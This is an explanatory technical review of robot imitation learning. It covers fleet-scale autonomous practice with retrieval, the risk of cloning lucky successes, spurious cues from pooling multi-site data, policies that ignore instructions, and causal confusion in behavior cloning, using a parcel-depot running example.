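*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes an approach called Collective Experience Learning, which never trains the policy on a failed action, even with a negative label. It uses failed episodes only as search queries, and the policy imitates actions from successful episodes.

The search for the dropped bag would work like this:

1. The software takes up to three seconds of the failed episode, ending a third of a second before the recording does. For the bag, this covers 1.67 to 4.67 seconds, which includes the grip.
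2. It reduces each frame to a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the robot's joint positions.
3. In every stored successful episode, it finds the stretch that best matches the query, frame by frame and in order. The successful stretch may last up to twice as long as the failed one.
4. It keeps the ten best matches and adds a second of movement before and after each.
5. Training samples the actions in these stretches more often.

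Newly stored actions start with a priority of 0.5. At each search, all priorities shrink by 12%, then actions that lie fully inside a retrieved stretch gain 1. After one search, a matching action has a priority of 0.44 + 1 = 1.44 and a non-matching one has 0.44, so training samples the matching action about 3.3 times as often. After 20 further searches without a match, only 8% of the boost remains.

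The window also limits which causes the search can find. If the arm had carried the bag for ten seconds before dropping it, the query would show only the carrying, and the search would probably return other stretches of carrying instead of better grips.

The experiment covered five tabletop tasks. For each, engineers first trained a policy on demonstrations and then on human corrections, using HG-DAgger. From then on the robots practiced without demonstrations or interventions. The team tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The success rates, with those of six people operating the robots remotely for comparison, were:

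| Task (robots practicing) | Demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet practice | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers (16) | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes (16) | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone (16) | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool (32) | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone (96) | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
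| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

The improvement on flowers was one extra success in 120 attempts, but the gains on the other tasks were large. On average, the final policies also did better than the people, whose results varied widely. One operator succeeded in packaging the phone in 5 of 20 attempts, and two others each succeeded in 19 of 20.

With 16 robots packaging phones, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. When the team turned off retrieval and sampled all successful actions equally, the rate fell to 64.2%. This was below the 79.2% measured before practice, so simply cloning the robots' own successes made the policy worse.

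Small fleets had the same problem even with retrieval. On every task, the smallest fleet tested finished below its starting point. Phone charging fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots, and phone packaging from 79.2% to 50.8% with four. Stool assembly fell from 81.7% to 75.0% with eight. The drops for flowers and clothes were only two or three attempts out of 120. According to the paper, a small fleet may collect too few successes to match the variety of its failures. Each robot practiced for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fleet size from that of total practice.

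The results also depended on the method's settings. The team tried six altered versions with 16 robots, and four ended with a lower success rate than they started with. Leaving out the extra second before and after each match reduced success to 57.5%, and making old priorities fade faster reduced it to 70.8%. An engineer copying the method at depot B could easily end up with a worse policy, and would need to check for that before deploying it.

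A version of RECAP averaged 85.8% on the same tasks, 11.5 points lower, but it had much less experience to learn from. For phone packaging, it used 458 new episodes and 978 from the earlier corrections, while the 96-robot run produced 9,834 in one day.

### When success is a poor guide

Suppose another arm grips a bag by the corner, and the bag slips but happens to land on the waiting robot. The log records a success, but imitating that grip would be a mistake because it will usually drop the bag.

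A policy that practices and then clones all its successes can still improve, even if some of those successes were lucky. Suppose it grips an object by the center and by the corner equally often, and that these grips succeed 90% and 50% of the time. Center grips then make up 0.45 / 0.70 = 64% of the successes, so a policy that clones them will grip the center 64% of the time, and 76% after another round. The lucky corner grips slow the improvement but don't reverse it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* proves more generally that cloning successes raises the success rate if they come from the current policy and the update is small enough.

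The experiment without retrieval did not meet these conditions, because it trained on successes from a series of earlier policies and its updates weren't necessarily small. Training on successes alone can also narrow a policy's behavior over successive rounds.

Luck misleads training more when training favors the best outcomes instead of the actions that work best on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates this with a gambling task. One action always earns a reward of 1, and two others may win or lose. Suppose a gamble wins 3 half the time and loses 5 the other half, for an average of −1. All the recorded rewards of 3 come from gambling, so a policy trained to produce the actions that earned 3 will gamble.

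The paper also uses the game Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent plays perfectly except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The first player can always win with careful play, or can gamble on a quick win by stacking four pieces in that column. The records of quick wins contain only the games in which the opponent failed to block.

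RECAP could have a similar problem, since it calculates each action's advantage from what happened after that particular action. Suppose that in 10% of the recorded actions at depot B, a robot flings the bag toward the waiting robot, and a third of the flings land. Successful flings are very fast, so they may have the highest advantages in the log. If engineers label only the top 10% of actions positive, as Amin and colleagues did for T-shirts to encourage speed, lucky flings would make up a third of the positive examples. The new policy would then fling a third of the bags, and two-thirds of those would end up on the floor.

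Wang and colleagues' method partly protects against this. Their critic learns from lucky and unlucky flings together, so its score for flinging should approach the average result. The optimistic quantile then compares scores across different actions rather than picking out the luckiest result of one action. This protection depends on having enough similar attempts to average over, which is least likely in rare situations.

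Retrieval can increase the weight of the mistake that caused a failure, because the successful episode that looks most like a failed corner grip may well be another corner grip that happened to work. The paper's mathematical argument for retrieval doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that training leaves the relative probabilities of different successful actions unchanged within each stage of a task. In practice, retrieval raised success by 22.5 points on phone packaging, so its benefits there must have outweighed any such harm.

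None of this has shown up as a serious problem in the reported robot tasks, where careful movements give fairly predictable results. Picking from a heap involves more chance, because packages can be hidden and suction cups worn. A simple precaution would be to judge an action by its results over many similar picks before increasing its weight in training.

### Why earlier results were less encouraging

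In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They trained a policy on a few human demonstrations, let it practice by itself, and retrained it on the demonstrations and its own successes. They tested this on two real and five simulated tasks, with more than 100 hours of autonomous practice.

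Adding the robot's successes to its training data typically raised the success rate by 10 to 20%, and the gains soon leveled off. In a few cases the policy got slightly worse. Further rounds helped on some tasks but made no difference or hurt performance on others. A few more human demonstrations often worked better than ten times as many autonomous successes.

The team also used failures to decide where to collect data. They recorded the starting positions where the policy had failed, then gathered new successes near them. Autonomous successes from these positions helped no more than randomly chosen ones, but human demonstrations from the same positions helped more than an equal number from random positions. When a policy lacks a skill, its rare successes from a hard starting position may not show a reliable way to do the task, whereas a person can demonstrate one.

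The 2026 experiments began with large pretrained models, whereas Mirchandani and colleagues trained small single-task policies from scratch, some of them on only two demonstrations. The policy that packaged phones already succeeded 79.2% of the time before fleet practice, so it mainly needed to become more reliable.

The newer methods also do more than clone successes. When *Learning from Fleet Experience* removed retrieval and used roughly the 2024 recipe, the policy got worse, in line with the earlier finding. Unlike the 2024 recipe, though, this version didn't mix the original demonstrations into the practice data, which may matter.

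The two studies differ more clearly on the value of further human data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, corrections stopped helping as the fleet grew. When the number of robots receiving corrections doubled from 8 to 16, the phone packaging score rose only from 65.0% to 67.5%, and the stool assembly score fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. Autonomous practice kept improving phone packaging up to 96 robots. Human data may therefore be more useful while a policy is learning how to do a task, and autonomous data more useful once it succeeds most of the time. Nobody has tested this directly by devoting the same number of human hours to each.

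### The human work that remains

Autonomous practice in these experiments still requires people to judge outcomes and reset the scene. During the 96-robot run, the fleet completed about 24 episodes a minute. If judging and resetting took 30 seconds per episode, those tasks alone would keep 12 people busy. That is far fewer than one person per robot, but the number grows with the fleet unless engineers automate the work.

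Mirchandani and colleagues show why it is difficult to automate the recognition of success. They wanted a robot to practice folding socks, and trained a classifier to recognize successful attempts using 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labeled attempts. It was still wrong 10 to 20% of the time. Such errors do more harm when the policy fails more often. If the classifier mislabeled 15% of successes and 15% of failures, about 4% of the episodes it accepted would really be failures with a policy that succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 29% for a policy that succeeded 30% of the time.

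Resets also caused trouble. In a task where the robot hung an oven mitt on a hook, the mitt got stuck or fell out of reach about once every 100 attempts, until the team tied a string to it so the robot could pull it back. The mitt also seemed to lose its shape with constant handling, and the success rate of an unchanged policy dropped over a day. The team eventually switched to rigid objects.

A working depot avoids part of this labor. The next package arrives without anyone arranging it, and Amazon's system already records whether each pick succeeded, though someone still has to retrieve a dropped bag from the floor. All three newer methods also depended on extensive earlier human work. Wang and colleagues started with 337 hours of demonstrations. Before practicing on its own, the phone-packaging policy had learned from 978 episodes in which people controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded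 frames.

### New robots and new surroundings

*Learning from Fleet Experience* provides the clearest test of whether the gains carry over to other robots. Two robots of the same model can differ in calibration and wear, which can matter a great deal. When the team trained policies on data from only one robot in the correction stage, stool-assembly success on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. The team suggests that such policies had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With larger fleets, the final policies worked almost equally well on both test robots.

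However, those robots were the same model as the others and did the same tasks. All the practice took place at one site. The clothes-folding task used the same three garment colors in training and testing. The 97.3% average is therefore weak evidence of how well the robots would work in a new depot with different lighting and packages.

Wang and colleagues varied the products, clutter, shelves and store layouts in their grocery tests, but they report one score per task, without separating familiar layouts from new ones. Amin and colleagues had π\*0.6 fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is encouraging, but they didn't run the earlier policy in the same home, so it's unclear how much of the ability came from retraining.

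## How combining data from different sites creates false cues

Pooling logs from many sites lets a fleet's policy train on more than one set of surroundings, but it can also introduce a false cue that none of the separate logs contains.

Suppose robot arms at two depots pick from heaps of boxes and soft bags. Depot A's arm picks only boxes, and its camera hangs to the left of the belt. Depot B's arm picks only bags, and its camera hangs to the right. Each episode includes an instruction, "pick the box" or "pick the bag", and every recorded pick is correct. A policy trained on both logs can predict the recorded actions equally well from the instruction or from the camera's position. If depot A later asks for bags, a policy that relies on the camera's position will keep picking boxes.

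### An exact definition

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, treat an observation as the product of many factors, such as the instruction, the position of an object, the background and the camera view. They call the factors that determine the right action u and all the others v. If y is the right action, then

p(y | u, v) = p(y | u).

The training data contain a spurious correlation if u and v are nevertheless dependent:

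p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v).

At the depots, u includes the requested package and v includes the side the camera is on. If each depot supplies half of the episodes and u and v were independent, a quarter of the episodes would combine a request for a bag with a left-hand camera. The pooled log has no such episodes. Shortcut learning occurs when the trained policy's actions depend on v as well as u. A spurious correlation makes this possible, but the policy may still learn to follow the instruction.

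The spurious correlation between camera and package holds in every episode, so more of the same data would not teach the policy to disregard it. By contrast, if operators picked the wrong package in a random 5% of episodes, their errors would be noise that follows no pattern, and with enough data the policy could learn to disregard them.

Relying on the camera also differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted policy memorizes details of particular episodes, so it does worse on other episodes from the same depots, whereas a policy that relies on the camera does well on them because they contain the same link.

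Unlike covariate shift, a spurious correlation is already in the training data. Both problems are present when depot A starts getting requests for bags, because the log doesn't contain that combination of request and camera view. A policy that follows instructions can handle this shift, but one that relies on the camera view instead will fail.

### Measuring the false cue

Xing and colleagues measure the strength of the link using entropy, H, which is uncertainty in bits. A factor with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n, so a factor that never varies has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. They scale it to run from 0, for independent factors, to 1, when each factor determines the other:

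Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Consider two sites that supply equal amounts of data and have no objects or camera views in common. Assume also that u and v are independent within each site. The value then follows in four steps:

1. Identifying the object in an episode takes 1 bit for the site, plus the average uncertainty about the object within a site. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2.
2. In the same way, H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂))/2.
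3. The camera view reveals the site, which is 1 bit of information about the object. Within the site it reveals nothing more, so I(u, v) = 1.
4. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sites, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then Ī = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

With one object and one camera view per site, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally likely objects and four equally likely views per site, each entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī is 4/12, or 1/3.

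The formula doesn't include the number of episodes, so its value is the same whether each depot supplies 200 episodes or 200,000. Adding next month's logs therefore doesn't remove the false cue. This result expresses the warning from Sinha and colleagues mathematically.

Variety within the sites weakens the cue without removing it. With one object per site, the camera view is enough to predict every pick. At 1/3, the view still identifies the site with certainty, but a policy that relied on the view alone would have to guess among four objects, so training strongly favors using the instruction as well.

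By this measure, adding sites with nothing in common makes the problem worse. If m sites supply equal amounts of data and have no objects or views in common, the view carries log₂ m bits of information about the object. For ten depots with four objects and four views each, Ī is 3.32 / (3.32 + 2), or about 0.62, nearly twice the value for two depots.

Large collections of robot data have much the same structure. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million episodes from many separately collected datasets. Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset. In simulation, they asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently picked up a Coke instead, which is a task found only in a different dataset.

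### When variety helps and when it backfires

Xing and colleagues also tested in simulation whether variety within sites and similarity between them reduce shortcut learning. A robot arm had to move a bowl to a plate in ten tasks that differed in where the bowl started. They split the tasks between two datasets, each with its own range of camera angles, and trained policies on both. They then tested the policies on each group of tasks using the other group's camera angles.

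Widening the range of camera angles within each dataset reduced shortcut learning in all three policies tested, and so did moving the two ranges closer together. The policies never succeeded from the swapped angles under the worst conditions but sometimes did under better ones. As conditions improved, they stopped doing the wrong task before they became able to do the right one. Adding bowl positions to each dataset helped the two policies that received instructions but not the one that saw only images. The team searched for the camera ranges at which behavior changed, so the results don't show how much variety a working depot needs.

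The formula can't explain why moving the ranges closer together helped, because it counts two camera views as different whether they are 1° or 60° apart. Xing and colleagues make a separate argument using a simple linear model. When the model's weights start at zero, the first training step changes the weight on each factor in proportion to that factor's covariance with the right action. If the numbers representing the two depots' camera views are three times as far apart, the weight on the view initially grows about three times as fast. Large networks are not linear, but the argument may explain why policies often favor the camera view over the instruction, since images from different datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ much more than the instructions do.

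In another test, adding viewpoints made the result worse. The team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own, and one vision-language-action model's success rate under the swapped conditions fell to zero. If each original viewpoint had covered five tasks, the change would have raised Ī from 0.46 to 1. A depot could cause the same problem by remounting its camera whenever it started handling a new kind of package.

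Variety can also make a task harder to learn. In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm to put pens in a holder while a second arm held the camera. They tested every policy with a moving camera. Training only on moving-camera footage gave 54.8% success, compared with 80.5% for footage in which the camera stayed still during each episode but changed position between groups of episodes. Mixing one part moving-camera footage with three parts still-camera footage gave 89.0%. The best ratio differed between models, so this one may not suit other fleets.

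*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that operators perform the same movement at different speeds, which gives the policy conflicting examples to copy. Removing these differences improved performance substantially, but this wouldn't suit a task like table tennis, where speed matters.

### Bridging two sites

Data common to two sites weakens the false cue more directly. Suppose both depots also start picking cardboard tubes, so that depot A's picks are half boxes and half tubes, and depot B's are half bags and half tubes. Each depot keeps its single camera view.

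In the pooled data, a quarter of the picks are boxes, a quarter are bags and half are tubes, so H(u) = 1.5 bits. The two views are equally common, so H(v) = 1 bit. Once the view is known, two equally likely objects remain, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The view has therefore supplied only 0.5 bits, and

Ī = 2 × 0.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.4.

The shared object reduces the value from 1 to 0.4, even though nobody has recorded a bag at depot A or a box at depot B.

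Xing and colleagues call such data a "bridge" and tested it on a real arm. They fine-tuned π₀ on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all seen from a left-hand camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all seen from a right-hand camera. Both bags were always on the table. The team then swapped the cameras. In a second version they added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras. In a third version they instead used software to generate an image from the other camera's position for every image in the original data. People watched the videos and scored each attempt as 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none. The average results were:

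| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The team ran ten trials per condition. If the two swapped pairings were the conditions, the success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The improvement from adding a third object is too large to attribute to chance, but 20 trials are too few to tell whether adding the object works better than synthetic views. The third object also increased the amount of data, and the team doesn't report a comparison with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original objects.

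Bridging data doesn't logically rule out the shortcut. A policy could fit all the depot data with the rule "if the instruction asks for a tube, pick a tube; otherwise go by the camera". In the experiment, π₀ evidently learned a more general rule. Perhaps, once it had to use the instruction for one object, using it for every object was simpler.

Tang and colleagues got a similar result using data from a different task. They trained an arm to pick up five kinds of object using demonstrations from a single fixed camera, and it succeeded 43% of the time when the camera moved. When pen-picking episodes from many viewpoints made up half of the training data, success on the same five objects rose to 83%, even though all the demonstrations with those objects still came from the original viewpoint.

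Data that bridges sites may matter most when the robots themselves differ. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) compared ways of using data from some robots to train another. Broad variety worked well for differences in camera view and appearance. For differences in the shape of the gripper or arm, it helped much more to use matched demonstrations, in which two robots do the same task with the same objects in the same layout and software aligns their movements in time. Composing the data this way improved success on real robots by an average of 22.5% over large unmatched datasets. A fleet with two models of arm might therefore learn more from a modest number of matched picks than from a much larger set of ordinary logs.

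### Editing images to break the link

Recording bridging data takes robot time, and old logs can't be recorded again. Image augmentation needs no new recordings because it trains on altered copies of existing images. Synthetic views like those Xing and colleagues used would remove the link between objects and cameras if they were perfect, since each object would appear equally often from each camera. In practice some shortcut behavior remained, possibly because a policy could tell generated images from real ones.

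The same team also swapped objects between scenes, using software that cut the target object out of an image, filled in the background and pasted in another object. In the real-world test, the original data always showed a banana on a yellow tablecloth from the left and a watermelon on a bare table from the right. Swapping the fruits reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulation, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68.

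Object swapping is limited for packages because it changes the image but not the recorded movement. Pasting a soft bag over a box at depot A would pair the bag with a grip that suits a box. The team reported only shortcut scores for these tests, so it isn't clear how often the robots completed the task.

Augmentation has to target the link that causes the problem. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulated test of swapped camera angles with another model. The model never completed the requested task, and its shortcut score was 73%. They then added a large body of other robot data with altered viewpoints, backgrounds, colors and image quality. Success under the original pairings rose from 68% to 82%, but success under the swapped pairings reached only 2%, because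 the added data didn't show the affected tasks from the missing angles. Someone testing only under the original pairings would have thought the problem was improving.

Kim and colleagues had more success by changing the training objective. They trained one network to give a clip and its altered copies similar codes, and another to represent the alteration. The policy then learned to predict the first network's code for the next few moments, while a penalty discouraged it from encoding the alteration. Success under the swapped pairings rose to 58%, and the shortcut score fell to 5%. On a real arm that had learned to associate a target's color with a viewpoint, success after the swap rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that didn't predict future codes did about as well, at 83.3%, so the benefit in this test seems to come from separating the task from its appearance.

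This approach requires engineers to know which visual differences are irrelevant. Kim and colleagues note that a background may be a false cue in one setting and part of the task in another. Their method also doesn't address false cues from object layouts, the wording of instructions or an operator's habits.

The camera view is irrelevant to which package the robot should pick at depot A, but the policy must account for the camera's position to move the suction cups to the right place. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) points out that a policy can infer this position from the table and floor, as long as the robot stays in the same place relative to them. If someone moves the robot, the table and floor become misleading cues.

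### Where the assumptions fail

The 4/(C + 4) formula assumes that u and v are independent within each site. Xing and colleagues found exceptions in Open X-Embodiment. In one dataset, people moving around the laboratory changed the background, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In another, each scene had its own tasks. In a third, the lighting changed occasionally, but the changes were unrelated to the tasks and did no harm.

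Even a dataset collected at one site for one task can contain a false cue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations included equal numbers of both movements, but each movement occurred more often with a particular background color. Identifying the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalancing the data gave a policy that succeeded 84% of the time.

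Tang and colleagues created a similar link with object positions. Within each group of episodes, they varied where the pens lay but kept the holder in a fixed place. The resulting policy succeeded 95.0% of the time with the holder in its usual position, and 71.9% when they moved it by its own diameter. Using many camera views did not prevent this drop, because the views didn't vary the holder's position. A policy trained on their mixed data scored 90.6% with the holder moved, but those data also included more holder positions, so the camera movement may not explain the higher score.

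The formula also assumes equal amounts of data from each site. Suppose each depot has four objects and four views of its own, but depot A supplies 90% of the episodes. Ī falls from 0.33 with equal amounts to 0.19, even though the camera view still identifies the depot every time, so a lower value doesn't always mean a safer dataset.

For sites that share some objects or views, Xing and colleagues give an upper limit:

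Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − S).

Here S is the sum, over both sites, of the fraction of episodes with a shared object and the fraction with a shared view. In the tube example, C = 2 and S = 1, so the limit is 0.6, above the true value of 0.4. If the sites share all their objects and views, S is 4 and the limit is 0.

That limit is wrong when shared items occur at different rates at different sites. Suppose both depots handle boxes and bags and use both camera positions. At depot A, 90% of requests are for boxes and 90% of episodes use the left-hand camera, while at depot B both figures are 10%. Within each depot, package and camera are independent. In the pooled data, however, box with left and bag with right each make up 41% of episodes, and the other two combinations make up 9% each. The true value of Ī is about 0.32, not 0. The proof treats a shared item as if it carried no information about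 the site, which is true only if the item is equally common at both.

Real depots will often be in this position, since they handle many of the same packages in different proportions. A false cue can remain even when every object and every view appears at each site. Engineers therefore need to check how often each object appears with each view, and may need to change how much each site contributes to training.

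### Ignored instructions and familiar places

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows policies relying on many cues besides the camera view. One common result is that a policy ignores its instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this with the inequality

I(l; a | o) ≤ H(l | o),

where l is the instruction, a the action and o the image. If the image leaves no doubt about the instruction, the right-hand side is 0, and the instruction can't add any information about the action. *APT* (2026) shows what this means for training. If the remaining uncertainty about the instruction is at most ε, the best policy that uses only images has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also uses instructions. Training then has almost no reason to prefer the policy that listens.

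Lian and colleagues trained a model on four sets of simulated tasks without giving it instructions. In three sets, each scene had one task, and the model succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, the same scene had several tasks, and the model succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for a model that received instructions. When they trained on two collections of real robot data, which were more varied, the loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The loss without instructions was more than 60% higher, which suggests that the instructions still carried useful information, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

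That experiment shows that instructions can be unnecessary, but not that policies ignore the instructions they were trained with. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the instruction from trained policies. On the same four sets of tasks, two widely used models, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, still succeeded 69.1% and 51.7% of the time. The team then asked for different but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π₀.₅, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

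A policy can respond to an instruction and still reach for the wrong place if it associates that instruction with a fixed location. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models almost always reached for the requested object's old position. The sixth, π₀.₅, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

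Zhang and colleagues found that π₀.₅ had located the moved object in the image but usually failed to act on it. Instructions influence its actions both directly and through the processed image. With objects moved, the unaltered policy reached the target 29 times out of 200 under a stricter count. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With objects in their usual places, the policy still reached the target 199 times out of 200 when the direct route was blocked, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, which suggests that the network had learned more than its behavior showed.

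Single words can become false cues too. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the model GR00T-N1.6 chose the correct object every time when instructions specified the top or bottom one, but only 5% of the time when they specified a color. The word "red" triggered a learned movement, such as moving down, regardless of where the red object was.

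### Backgrounds and joint positions

Some false cues affect how a robot moves rather than which task it does. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, a 2026 evaluation of robots that follow a surgeon's suture, changing the background reduced one policy's success rate from 50% to 10%. The policy misjudged depth in 70% of attempts, which suggests it had been using the background to estimate distance. A second policy's success rate fell from 65% to 10%, and it mostly failed to make a coherent attempt.

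Readings of the robot's own position can have the same effect. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot arm to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height, but in none of 30 at either 72 cm or 90 cm. Because the table's height never changed in training, the gripper's height predicted when to grasp as well as the sight of the pen did. When the team corrected the position reading for the new table height, the arm succeeded in all 30 attempts at both heights. When they instead removed the reading and added wide-angle cameras, it succeeded in 30 and 29. A depot's robots could suddenly fail in the same way if the depot installed a slightly higher conveyor belt.

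Some policies may still benefit from position readings. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of supplying them on 45 simulated tasks. All five raised average success, by between 1.1 and 3.1 percentage points, though only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from chance. Unlike the test that changed the table height, these tests did not deliberately break the link between the arm's position and the right action. Position readings can therefore help in familiar conditions and do harm in unfamiliar ones, as can a history of the robot's past actions.

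## How recorded actions create false cues and retraining reinforces them

A robot's observations show some of what it has just done. The camera image shows the arm moving, and some policies also receive their recent commands as input. In a demonstration, this information reflects the operator's actions, so it predicts the operator's next action very well. Once the policy is in control, the information reflects the policy's own actions, and one mistake can lead to many more of the same kind.

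### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive from a person's recorded driving. One receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions accurately, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on.

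Causal confusion means mistaking an effect of the expert's action, or something that accompanies it, for its cause. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes during 50 consecutive frames, and the brake light comes on and goes off one frame late. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it is right 99.8% of the time. But when a network following this rule controls the car, it waits for a light that comes on only after braking, so the car never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

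With the dashboard covered, the network can't use the easy rule and has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead. Giving a cloned policy more information can therefore make it worse. To separate causes from observations that merely correlate with the action, de Haan and colleagues use p(a | do(x)), the probability of the expert's action a when someone sets the observation x directly. If a mechanic switched the brake light on by hand, the driver wouldn't change what they were doing, so the light isn't a cause of braking.

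The experiments covered five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games. Some policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a number in the corner of the screen. These policies needed many more demonstrations to match those without the extra input, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted unseen expert actions better but scored lower when it played.

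The same pattern appears in results reproduced from an earlier study of simulated driving. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove the simulated car, it averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the other network.

### Searching for the real cause

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to learn many policies at once and find out which one works. If an observation consists of n separate features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or about a billion for n = 30. They train a single network while hiding a random set of features at each step, so that it can act on any subset. The search for the right subset can then use either of two kinds of evidence:

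- In trials, the network controls the task with different features hidden, and the total score of each episode shows which features help.
- In expert queries, an expert supplies the right action in states where the different subsets disagree most.

To avoid trying every subset, the method assumes that each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, a few dozen trial episodes closed most of the performance gap that the extra input had caused. Expert queries also helped on these two tasks and needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which required hundreds for hill climbing and tens of thousands for hopping to score similarly. Trial episodes also helped on all three Atari games, but expert queries didn't work there.

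The method needs features that correspond to separate things in the world. When the team scrambled the inputs of the hill-climbing task so that each number mixed several features, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A depot camera produces pixels, and separating a heap of packages into independent features is much harder than separating the ball and paddles in Pong. The trials may also be costly at a depot, because a policy with the wrong features hidden will drop packages.

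*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that varies the starting conditions of the demonstrations and needs neither trials nor expert queries. Because the engineers choose the starting state at random, any link between it and the expert's later actions must reflect a real influence. The method hides features that show no sign of such an influence. If its assumptions hold, including that the expert's way of acting never changes, it never hides a real cause, but it may leave some false ones visible. The tests covered only two simple simulated systems, a balancing pole and a two-jointed arm.

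### The car that stays stopped

A policy can make the same error even when its inputs include neither a brake light nor a record of its past actions. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In simulation, many of the cars stopped and never started again.

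Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the system records ten frames a second. The car stays still in 299 of the 300 frames. A network can predict the driver's action in almost all of them from the car's speed of zero, without learning anything about the light. When the light turns green, the speed is still zero, so the car stays where it is. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

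One study trained driving policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program with full knowledge of the simulated town. The share of episodes that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data, and ten hours gave the best overall results in most conditions. The study attributes this to a lack of variety, since all the driving came from one town and ordinary driving accumulated faster than unusual situations. This is direct evidence that adding similar recordings can strengthen a false cue, although the recordings were expert demonstrations and not the policy's own logs.

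The network needs the speed reading to judge when to brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it and also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to use visual evidence such as traffic lights and free road. Some cars still got stuck, but success in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic, it rose only from 54% to 56%.

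Later methods reduced the problem further. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) compressed each overhead view of the road into 128 numbers, then kept only the two whose past values helped predict the car's future speed. In simulation, this cut inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. The drop in collisions matters because a car can also avoid getting stuck by driving more aggressively. However, if the recorded variables leave out something that influences the speed, a number can help predict the speed without causing it.

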